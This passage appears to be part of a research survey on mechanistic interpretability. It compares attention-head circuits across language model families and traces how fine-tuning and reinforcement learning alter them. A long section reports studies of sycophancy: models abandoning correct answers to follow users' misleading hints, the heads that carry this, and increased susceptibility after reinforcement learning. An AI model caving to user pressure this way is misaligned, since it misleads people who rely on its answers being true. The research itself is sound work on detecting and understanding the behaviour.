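The families differ, however. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing early attention caused a clear drop in the third test, although restoring it had shown little effect. Early attention also contributed substantially in GPT-2 Large. Two studies suggest that early attention matters for factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, although Choe and colleagues found the effect of attention most concentrated in the fourth layer and Venkatesh identified layer 0.

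### One labelling circuit in three families

Gao and Gao compared a more fully described circuit in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM3-3B, a model from Hugging Face. The task is to label a new sentence by following examples with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" and "bar". In all three models, the computation resembles looking up an entry in a table:

1. Heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence, such as "pleasant", into the residual stream at its label.
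2. At the answer position, other heads work out the class of the new sentence.
3. "Reader" heads in later layers attend to the labels stored with a matching class and copy them.
4. "Brake" heads lower the logit of the most recent label, so that the model doesn't simply favour the label it saw last.

A separate signal, the gate, indicates whether any label has appeared more than once. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt and don't copy any label.

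Patching keys and values separately supports the idea of a table. In Qwen, after the two labels were swapped, patching in the new values for eight readers moved the logit difference by 2.16 towards the other label, while patching in the new keys moved it by 0.56 the opposite way. When one example was instead replaced with a sentence of the other class, patching in the new keys moved the logit difference by 0.55 towards the other label, and patching in the new values moved it by 0.10 the opposite way. The readers therefore use the keys to find a matching class and the values to retrieve its label.

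Gao and Gao tested whether the heads they identified were enough by replacing the outputs of all other heads at the answer position with outputs from another prompt. The table shows how far the logit difference moved from its value in the full model, so a perfectly faithful circuit would score 0. Results for a random set of heads of the same size are in brackets.

| Model | Heads kept | Labels "foo" and "bar" | Labels "zorp" and "quil" |
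|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 189 of 1,152 | +0.89 (−0.64) | +1.26 (−0.98) |
| SmolLM3-3B | 122 of 576 | +0.87 (−0.71) | +1.01 (−1.11) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 163 of 672 | +0.03 (−0.26) | +0.75 (−0.71) |

The chosen heads are enough to select the right label, but most of the circuits outperform the full model. In Qwen, the logit difference for "foo" and "bar" rose from 0.55 in the full model to 1.44 in the circuit, a faithfulness of about 260%. Gao and Gao attribute this to the late heads outside the circuit, many of which reduce the logit difference. The test leaves all earlier token positions intact, so it shows that the chosen heads can read the stored labels, but not that they can build the table.

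These results are also evidence against the idea that grouped-query attention generally produces circuits of one or two heads, because all three models use it and no single reader or brake was necessary in any of them.

The models carry out the steps differently in several ways:

- The gate is much weaker in Llama. When no label repeats, Llama still gives a label on 67% of prompts, compared with 10% for Qwen.
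- In Qwen, two heads carry 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class. SmolLM3 and Llama spread this step over many heads.
- In Qwen and SmolLM3, part of the readers' effect passes through attention in the last six layers. Llama's readers do not depend on such a relay.
- Qwen's main readers are in layers 21 to 29 of 36, while Llama's are in layers 14 to 27 of 28.

Gao and Gao counted a step as replicated if the same intervention had a reliable effect in the same direction and a matched control did not. Effect sizes were allowed to differ, and they differed by up to a factor of three. This is good evidence for a shared algorithm with similar component roles, but it doesn't show that the models represent classes or labels in the same way.

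Some of the agreement also follows from the design of attention, because any model that does the task this way needs somewhere to put unused attention. Finding such a place in three models is therefore weak evidence that training tends to produce the same circuit. The brakes are better evidence, because the architecture doesn't require them.

Training data can determine whether a model learns the gate. Gao and Gao trained small transformers with the same architecture on different versions of the task. In one version, copying the matching label was always correct, and six models trained on it learned no gate. In another, the right answer was unpredictable whenever no label repeated, and all four models that learned this version had a gate. A difference between two circuits may therefore come from the training data rather than the architecture.

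The same heads also recurred in Qwen3 models of different sizes. The five strongest readers and five strongest brakes had the same layer and head numbers in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, which have 36 layers each. The two smaller models, with 28 layers each, shared their two strongest brakes and nine reader positions. Gao and Gao could not determine why, but the task alone should not produce such matches, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. The models may have had related starting weights. If so, the matches are only weak evidence that independently trained models would use the same positions.

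A second in-context task also showed both similarities and differences between models. Wessel studied Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B on three-token patterns, ABA or ABB, like those Li and Webb used. All three models had heads that turn tokens into roles, heads that continue the pattern of roles, and heads that retrieve the right token. The circuit was detectable after a single example, when Gemma was right on only 17% of ABA prompts. Patching in the outputs of the circuit's heads from a ten-example prompt raised Gemma's accuracy to 88%.

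The heads that continue the pattern were more abstract in Llama than in Gemma and Qwen. Wessel patched their outputs between prompts that followed the same rule but had no tokens in common. In Llama, this worked about as well as patching between prompts that shared tokens. In Gemma and Qwen, it achieved only 69% and 52% of the improvement on ABA prompts. The heads have the same role in all three models, but their outputs seem to include more information about particular tokens in Gemma and Qwen.

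### English and Chinese models

*The Same but Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-2 small with a distilled version of CPM, a Chinese-only model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the John and Mary task and a Chinese translation of it. GPT-2 preferred the right name 99.5% of the time and CPM 84.5%.

GPT-2 small and CPM both have heads that detect the repeated name, heads that turn attention away from it, and heads that copy the other name. They differ mainly in the heads that lower a name's logit. GPT-2 small has negative name movers, which lower the logit of the right answer. CPM instead has a copy-suppression head, which reads directly from the duplicate-token heads and lowers the logit of the repeated name.

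Language probably does not explain this difference, because Tigges and colleagues found copy-suppression heads in Pythia, which is trained mainly on English. Copy-suppression heads and negative name movers may also be more alike than their names suggest. According to Gao and Gao, McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression in 2023 as a general function of heads like the negative name movers.

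Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested whether BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, uses the same heads for a task in English and Chinese. They recorded how often each head contributed strongly to the computation on 50 examples in each language. These frequencies had a correlation of 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions of the task, compared with 0.48 between the English version and an unrelated English task. The second correlation is a baseline, since heads that are active on many tasks can produce a moderate correlation. Using path patching, they then found that most of the same heads had the same roles in both languages.

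The researchers also chose a task that the two languages handle differently. English verbs change form in the past tense, as in "walk" and "walked", but Chinese verbs don't. In Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, some heads copied the verb in both languages, while two others promoted past-tense forms and were active mainly in English. Ablating the last few MLP blocks reduced the share of English prompts on which the right verb was the top prediction from 58% to 18%, but the share for Chinese prompts hardly changed, going from 25% to 24%.

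This suggests that the model adds language-specific components to a shared mechanism. The Chinese result is weaker evidence, because the model gave the right verb as its top answer on only a quarter of prompts to begin with. Setting outputs to zero in the ablations could also disrupt English for reasons unrelated to tense.

### Models without attention

Mamba, a state-space model, compresses earlier tokens into a hidden state of fixed size instead of attending to them. It has no attention heads to match with a transformer's, so researchers have to compare the two models' algorithms or representations.

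*Towards Universality* (2024) compared how transformers and Mamba continue repeated text. Transformers do this mainly with previous-token heads and induction heads, and Mamba used a similar mechanism, implemented slightly differently. This supports weak universality, but the task is so simple that there may be few other efficient ways to do it.

Studies of Mamba's representations seem to disagree. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found that the vast majority of features have nearly identical geometry in the two architectures. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that only 5% of features could be transferred between them. It also reported an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23.

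Both findings could be right. Two models might arrange their features for singular and plural nouns in the same way, but use them differently to choose a verb. Similar geometry shows that the models make similar distinctions, but testing whether they use those distinctions in the same circuit requires interventions.

### What each comparison tested

The table uses the levels of sameness defined earlier. "Concentration" is not one of them, because two models could each rely on a single head even if those heads do different things.

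| Study | Task | Models | Level tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | Names, repeated tokens, facts | Pythia, Qwen2.5 | Concentration | Qwen needed fewer ablations, but each removed several query heads |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Number comparison | GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M | Component roles | Two specific heads in GPT-2; five heads and possibly an MLP block in Pythia |
| Choe and colleagues | Facts | 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models | Component roles | Early attention mattered more in Qwen, though the tests disagree |
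| Gao and Gao | Labelling sentences | Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B, Llama-3.2-3B | Component roles, connections, algorithm | Same main steps; different gate strength, concentration and late connections |
| Gao and Gao | Labelling sentences | Qwen3, four sizes | Head coordinates | Strongest heads matched in models with the same number of layers |
| Wessel | ABA and ABB patterns | Gemma 2-2B, Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B | Component roles | Same three stages; outputs most abstract in Llama |
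| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Names in English and Chinese | GPT-2 small, CPM | Component roles, connections | Similar circuits with different suppressing heads |
| *Towards Universality* | Repeated text | Transformers, Mamba | Algorithm | Similar, with small differences in implementation |
| *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* | Feature comparison | Transformers, state-space models | Representations | Nearly identical geometry for most features |
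| *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* | Feature and circuit comparison | Transformers, Mamba | Representations, function | Similar activations, but only 5% of features transferred |

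## What fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to circuits

Models from different developers differ in many ways at once, but a base model and its post-trained versions share an architecture and pretrained weights. Any difference between their circuits therefore comes from post-training or measurement error. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Many developers then add preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers.

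Post-training could affect a circuit in at least four ways:

| Outcome | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| It builds the circuit | The heads matter for the task in the tuned model but not in the base model, even on prompts the base model can handle |
| It strengthens the circuit | The same heads do the same jobs in both models, with larger effects after training |
| It changes when the model uses the circuit | The base model already uses the heads on some kinds of prompt, and the tuned model uses them on others |
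| It moves the circuit | After training, ablating the original heads matters much less and ablating other heads matters more |

We cannot tell how a circuit has changed from accuracy alone. A model might improve because of new heads, stronger heads or wider use of existing ones, and its circuit might move while its accuracy stays the same. Several of these changes can happen together.

### Entity tracking in Llama-7B

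In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) made an early case that fine-tuning strengthens circuits a model already has. They gave Llama-7B prompts that place objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and end with "Box F contains the". They compared Llama with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, trained on users' conversations with a chatbot, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. Goat's developers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them, while FLoat's training changed all the weights. Arithmetic training raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the training data had nothing to do with boxes.

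Prakash and colleagues used path patching to find a circuit of 72 heads in Llama. Some heads collect information where the prompt first mentions the box's label. Others detect the right object's position and send that information to the answer position, where "value fetcher" heads use it to attend to the object and copy it. This is much like symbol binding in reverse, from a label to its content.

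They then kept the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They also searched Goat for a new circuit, found one with 175 heads, and tested it in all four models.

| Model | Full model | Llama's 72 heads | Goat's 175 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 77% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 76% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 81% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 79% |

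The attention heads in Llama's circuit keep 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy when used alone in those models, while random sets of heads keep almost none. In Goat and FLoat, these heads alone are also more accurate than the full Llama model.

Goat's circuit includes 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, and Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added Goat's other heads. The difference in circuit size is weak evidence for this, because they started from 90 candidate heads in Llama and 200 in Goat before removing the superfluous ones. The heads in Goat's circuit also work better in Llama than Llama's own 72 do, so many of the "added" heads seem to have been useful before fine-tuning.

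To check what the heads do, the researchers patched them between prompts. If a head carries the object's position, patching its output from a prompt that asks about the third box into another prompt should make the model name the third object in that second prompt. The heads had the same roles in all four models, and the value fetchers were better at retrieving the right object after fine-tuning.

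### Patching between models

Ordinary activation patching moves activations between two prompts in one model. Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching, which moves them between models instead. They ran Llama on a prompt, replaced the outputs of one group of heads with those of the same heads in Goat or FLoat on the same prompt, and let the rest of Llama compute as usual.

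Replacing the outputs of Llama's value fetchers with those from the fine-tuned models was enough to raise Llama to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Doing the same for the heads that transmit positions also raised accuracy considerably. This works only if Llama's later layers can use a fine-tuned model's activations, so it is evidence that fine-tuning preserved much of the original representation.

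The method does not show which weights caused the improvement, because a value fetcher may only be passing on better information from earlier components. The gain from patching the position transmitters suggests that at least some of the improvement arises before the value fetchers.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to find the weights that fine-tuning changed directly. They copy the fine-tuned weights of one attention head or MLP neuron into the base model, run the base model on an unchanged prompt, and measure how much of the tuned model's behaviour returns. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early neuron detect an instruction, and a head that fine-tuning left unchanged carries the signal onwards. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model restores the signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect because they are the same in both models, but copying the neuron's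 weights restores the signal.

They applied this to base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks were six kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas. Since no single next token shows whether a model is following such an instruction, they measured an internal signal instead. They averaged the difference between the tuned model's residual stream with and without the instruction, which gave a direction $v$. With $s(M)$ for the similarity between model $M$'s residual stream and $v$, the score of component $c$ is

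$$E(c) = \frac{s(M_{\text{base}} \text{ with tuned weights in } c) - s(M_{\text{base}})}{s(M_{\text{tuned}}) - s(M_{\text{base}})}$$

On the capitals task in the 3-billion-parameter model, cross-model activation patching favoured heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the middle-layer heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them alone recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers also traced which neurons supplied the 20 most important heads. For a typical head, weight patching had also selected about 35% of these neurons. They conclude that early neurons are likely places where instruction tuning stored the new behaviour, while the heads gather and route the resulting signal.

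The method has some bias towards early components, because a copied component still gets its input from the base model. An early neuron gets nearly the same input in both models, but a later head may need a signal that only the tuned model produces, and then copying its weights alone would do little. For heads, the method also copies only the query and output weights, because several heads may share their keys and values. So a low score for a late head is weak evidence that its weights did not change in an important way.

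Restoring 2,000 early neurons chosen for one instruction usually helped that instruction most, so the six tasks have similar stages but only partly share neurons. Finding these neurons exactly, by testing every neuron, took about 25 hours in the smallest model and 20 days in the largest. A gradient estimate took 6 seconds in the smallest model, where it agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons, and 28 seconds in the largest, where it agreed on 49%.

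### Misleading hints and shared heads

A common explanation for sycophancy is that post-training teaches it, for example because human raters prefer responses that agree with them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, tested whether post-training builds the heads responsible. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong option and looked at cases where a model answered correctly without the hint but switched to the wrong option with it. They call such a switch "caving". Their main tests used four kinds of hint:

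- a user's suggestion, such as "I think the answer is B"
- a false record of the model having already given the wrong answer
- an irrelevant fact about the wrong option
- an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label

For each model, they patched one head at a time, replacing its output at the answer position with its output on the prompt without the hint, and ranked the heads by how many switched answers this reversed. They then patched the top heads at the same time, mostly on cases they had not used for the ranking. The table combines results for all four kinds of hint.

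| Model | Answers reversed by 8 heads | Answers reversed by 16 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 44% | 58% |

In the first three models, random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8% of the switches. Llama's figure is slightly inflated because a fifth of its test cases were also used to select the heads. The effect is clearly more spread out in Qwen-2.5-14B. In Llama and Gemma-2-9B, heads selected using three kinds of hint also reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth kind.

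Gupta and colleagues divide the heads into "readers", which usually attend to the letter of the hinted option, and "writers", which have large patching effects but usually attend elsewhere. The evidence that readers pass the hint to writers, as their names suggest, is limited to Gemma-2-2b. Patching three readers in that model reversed 17 of 76 switched answers, but only 1 when the researchers froze the writers. Patching three random heads from the same layers reversed 10 answers, but only 3 with the writers frozen. The writers therefore pass on signals from many heads, including some that are not readers.

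The shared heads could also be ones that every multiple-choice answer passes through. In that case, any hint that changes the answer would change their outputs, and patching them would undo the switch. Llama's main writer, L17 H24, has the same layer and head number as the decision head that Sun, Kong and colleagues found in the earlier Llama-3 8B. They showed that persuasive text works mainly by changing where this head attends. Restoring only its attention weights from a run without persuasion raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for restoring its whole output. Earlier heads attend to keywords in the persuasive text and alter the vectors at the options, which makes the decision head attend to the wrong option.

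*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) separates the heads that carry a user's opinion from those that retrieve an answer. It patches from an ordinary question into two altered versions, one with a wrong opinion added and one with the letters of the right option and a wrong option swapped. Both changes lead the model to give a different letter, but only the opinion makes its answer wrong. A head that helps retrieve any answer should matter in both versions, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the first.

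In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both versions, with a correlation of 0.85. Several heads in earlier layers had large effects only when the prompt contained an opinion. Patching the four strongest of these "opinion heads" reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, on questions chosen because the opinion had changed the model's answer. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads.

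This suggests that Gupta and colleagues' circuit both retrieves answers and carries outside influence. L17 H24 is in the layers where Llama retrieves answers, while two other writers are in layer 15, where opinions already affect the residual stream. Four kinds of hint might therefore share a route for outside influence, the ordinary route for answers, or both.

Results on questions without lettered options support this distinction, since the opinion heads seem less tied to such options than the combined circuit is. On open trivia questions with a stated opinion, Gupta and colleagues' circuit reversed only 15.6% of switched answers in Gemma-2-2b and 7.1% in Llama, compared with up to 7.1% and 5.4% for random heads. When Chen, Ying and colleagues tested trivia questions, eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as on multiple-choice questions.

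Which heads are involved also depends on the form of the pressure. When a user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten strongest early heads were the same as when the user suggested another answer. Several of the others encoded the original right answer, which Chen, Ying and colleagues interpret as a sign that these heads suppress it. Gupta and colleagues' heads reversed 75% of the answers that Gemma-2-2b gave up after a challenge, but 44% in Llama, below the 50% threshold for success they had set in advance.

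### Does post-training build these heads?

If post-training had built the behaviour into these heads, restoring the base model's versions in a tuned model should reduce caving. Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned Llama model. The model then chose the hinted option on 81% to 82% of prompts, compared with 80% before. In Gemma-2-2b, the figure fell from 100% to between 95% and 99%.

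Copying weights can change the behaviour when it includes other parts of the model. Copying all of Tulu's first 12 layers into the Llama base model raised the share of hinted answers from 21% to 90%, and copying only the MLP blocks of the first two layers raised it to 57%. This fits the evidence from weight patching that early MLP weights can store a change that later heads carry out. But these results don't show that the copied layers store a tendency to agree, because copying them also made the base model much better at answering questions in a chat format.

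The prompt format explains much of the difference between base and chat models. Prompts for chat models contain markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, and many base models answer poorly when a prompt contains these markers. A model that rarely answers correctly has few correct answers to abandon, so the table shows the caving rate only on questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without a hint.

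| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In chat format, post-training seems to create caving in Llama and Gemma. In plain text, the base models cave often, and post-training makes them more resistant. OLMo-2 is an exception because it caved more in plain text after post-training, though the increase was no longer statistically significant when the researchers measured caving from the text the model generated instead of its scores for each letter.

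The most direct evidence that the heads already work in the base model comes from prompting it to behave more like an assistant, without any training. Gupta and colleagues put eight ordinary user-assistant exchanges before each question. On questions where an aligned Llama switches to the hinted option, the base model then chose that option 69% of the time, up from 22%. Patching six of the heads found in the instruction-tuned model undid 53% of the switches that the added exchanges caused, while patching random sets of heads undid at most 7%. Nearly all of the effect came from the writer heads.

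The markers for user and assistant also mattered. When the researchers wrote the same exchanges as plain questions and answers, the hint had no more effect than with no preceding exchanges. On 41 questions that the base model answered correctly with either version, it followed the hint on 19 after exchanges with markers and on none after exchanges without markers.

A little fine-tuning had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama base model on about 200 general assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading hint. In chat format, the model then chose the hinted option on 86% to 94% of prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads from the instruction-tuned Llama undid 54% to 73% of the resulting switches, while random heads undid at most 3%. Even training on 200 examples of code made the model switch to the hinted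 option about as often as the full training did.

These figures include questions that the model got wrong even without a hint. Without one, the briefly trained model answered only about half the questions correctly, compared with 73% for Tulu, so some of its extra susceptibility may reflect weaker knowledge. On a separate set of questions, chosen without regard to any model's answers, the hint raised the probability of the wrong option by the same amount in both models. The experiment is good evidence that general assistant training can extend the use of existing heads to chat prompts, even without examples that reward agreement.

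Chen, Ying and colleagues also found signs of strengthening when they compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. Of the ten strongest heads of each type, the two models shared seven opinion heads and nine retrieval heads. The retrieval heads had almost the same average effect before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118). The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model.

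Choosing heads because they are strong in the tuned model exaggerates this difference, but early heads generally had larger effects after tuning. The prompt format is harder to rule out as a cause. Chen, Ying and colleagues kept the wording of the opinion the same, but gave it to the base model as plain text and to the tuned model in a chat format. Given how much the format matters in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, part of the apparent strengthening could be a difference in when the heads are active. Running both models in both formats would separate the effect of tuning from that of the format.

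### From preference optimisation to reinforcement learning

Developers usually release only a base model and a final model, but Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 have public checkpoints after each stage of post-training. For both, the last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues compared the final models with the checkpoints just before this stage, which had been trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

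Susceptibility, the amount by which a hint raises the probability of the hinted option, rose during the final stage of training in 12 of 13 tests, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The increases were modest, between 0.009 and 0.116. The exception was Tulu-3-70B, whose susceptibility did not change, but reinforcement learning had altered its weights 45 times less than those of the 8-billion-parameter version. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama was about 0.15 less susceptible than Tulu-3-8B, although both start from the same base model, so the increase depends on how developers train the model.

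To find out what had changed, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the attention weights that the other produced on the same prompt. They made the swap in six middle layers, just below the first reader head, and left all other computation to the receiving model. With $S$ for susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

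If a DPO checkpoint has a susceptibility of 0.40, the final model has 0.48, and the swap raises the DPO checkpoint to 0.46, then $M$ is 0.75. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, $M$ was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two directions for Tulu-3-8B, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo-2-7B. The models' answers to questions without hints stayed correct. On two other kinds of hint, susceptibility differed measurably between checkpoints in three of the four combinations of model and hint, and the swap closed 48% to 78% of that difference.

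The result partly failed a rule that Gupta and colleagues had set in advance. They required the six middle layers to move more than twice as much of the difference as any control set of layers that excluded both the middle layers and the readers' layers. In Tulu, two random control sets moved 63% to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers. Both included layer 17, which contains the main writer. The researchers then tested 20 new random sets in each model, this time also excluding layer 17, and none moved as much as 30%. This supports the claim that the difference runs through a particular part of the network, but they chose the new rule after seeing the failure and tested it on the same questions.

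The readers themselves explain less of the difference in susceptibility between checkpoints. Swapping attention only in the readers' layers moved susceptibility about halfway to the other checkpoint's level in OLMo, but further away from it in Tulu. Swapping only the queries in the middle layers moved it 46% to 57% of the way across the two models, so reinforcement learning seems to change the queries as well as the keys they are matched against. As with cross-model activation patching, the weights responsible could be in earlier layers, because these also affect the attention patterns.

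Gupta and colleagues list 13 criteria they had set in advance that their results did not meet. For example, they expected the readers to attend more often to the hinted letter after reinforcement learning on the four standard kinds of hint, but in Tulu the increase was too small to be reliable. They kept the criteria in a project log without external timestamps. The swap experiment also covers only two pairs of checkpoints, with 57 and 54 questions.

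A small change to an existing circuit can greatly alter a model's susceptibility to persuasion. Sun, Kong and colleagues trained a correction to the decision heads' keys that uses only two features from each token. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 percentage points in four models and preserved about 95% of their correct decisions on ordinary prompts. Reversing the correction lowered accuracy by 31 to 42 points. The experiment shows that post-training could change susceptibility through these heads, but it doesn't show what post-training actually did to them, because all the models studied had already been post-trained.

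### Circuits that move

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Navigating by Old Maps* that fine-tuning often moves circuits. They criticize a practice they call "locate-then-update", in which a developer finds the parts of a model that matter for a task and trains only those, freezing the rest. If full training would have moved the task to other components, freezing those components prevents the model from finding the better solution.

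They fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B on tasks including arithmetic, sentiment and Boolean logic, while training the models to keep their performance on another task. They extracted circuits repeatedly during training, using individual weight matrices as components. To measure change, they added up the differences in each connection's causal effect $I$ between two states of the model, $\theta$ and $\theta'$:

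$$\text{circuit distance} = \sum_{i,j}\left|I_{ij}^{\theta} - I_{ij}^{\theta'}\right|$$

They also measured circuit stability, the correlation between the rankings of connections that they got from different samples of the task's examples.

Circuits changed substantially during training, and attention changed much more than MLP blocks. Even on a task that the model already did with more than 85% accuracy, fine-tuning replaced many of the important components. Chen, Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit found before training is an unreliable guide to which components will matter afterwards. They suggest that locate-then-update methods have seemed successful because researchers mostly tried them on factual knowledge, which depends more on the more stable MLP blocks.

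Circuit distance alone can't show that a circuit has moved, because it also increases when existing connections get stronger. Suppose two connections have effects of 0.3 and 0.1. If fine-tuning doubles both, the distance before rescaling is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If they swap effects instead, it is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. A change in which components are important is better evidence of movement.

Some of the distance may also be noise, since repeated extractions from one model can give different circuits. Attention was less stable than the MLP blocks, and the distance formula does not subtract this variation, so attention could seem to change more than it does.

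The circuit results are compatible with those from weight patching, though they appear to conflict. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found that instruction tuning changed MLP weights more than attention weights, while Chen, Chen and colleagues found that the MLP parts of circuits were more stable. Both can be true because an MLP block can learn something new and keep its place in the circuit, and an attention head can become more or less important when its input changes, even if its weights do not.

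Differences in training may explain much of the disagreement with Prakash and colleagues. They studied a skill that improved as a side effect of training on something else, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues trained directly on each task for ten passes through the data. Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the old heads still worked, which is different from whether they were still the most important. In Goat, the old circuit kept 89% of the model's accuracy, while the new one, which lacked a quarter of the old heads, kept 99%. A developer who trained only the 72 heads in Llama's circuit would have started with a largely working circuit, but would have frozen most of the heads in Goat's final circuit.
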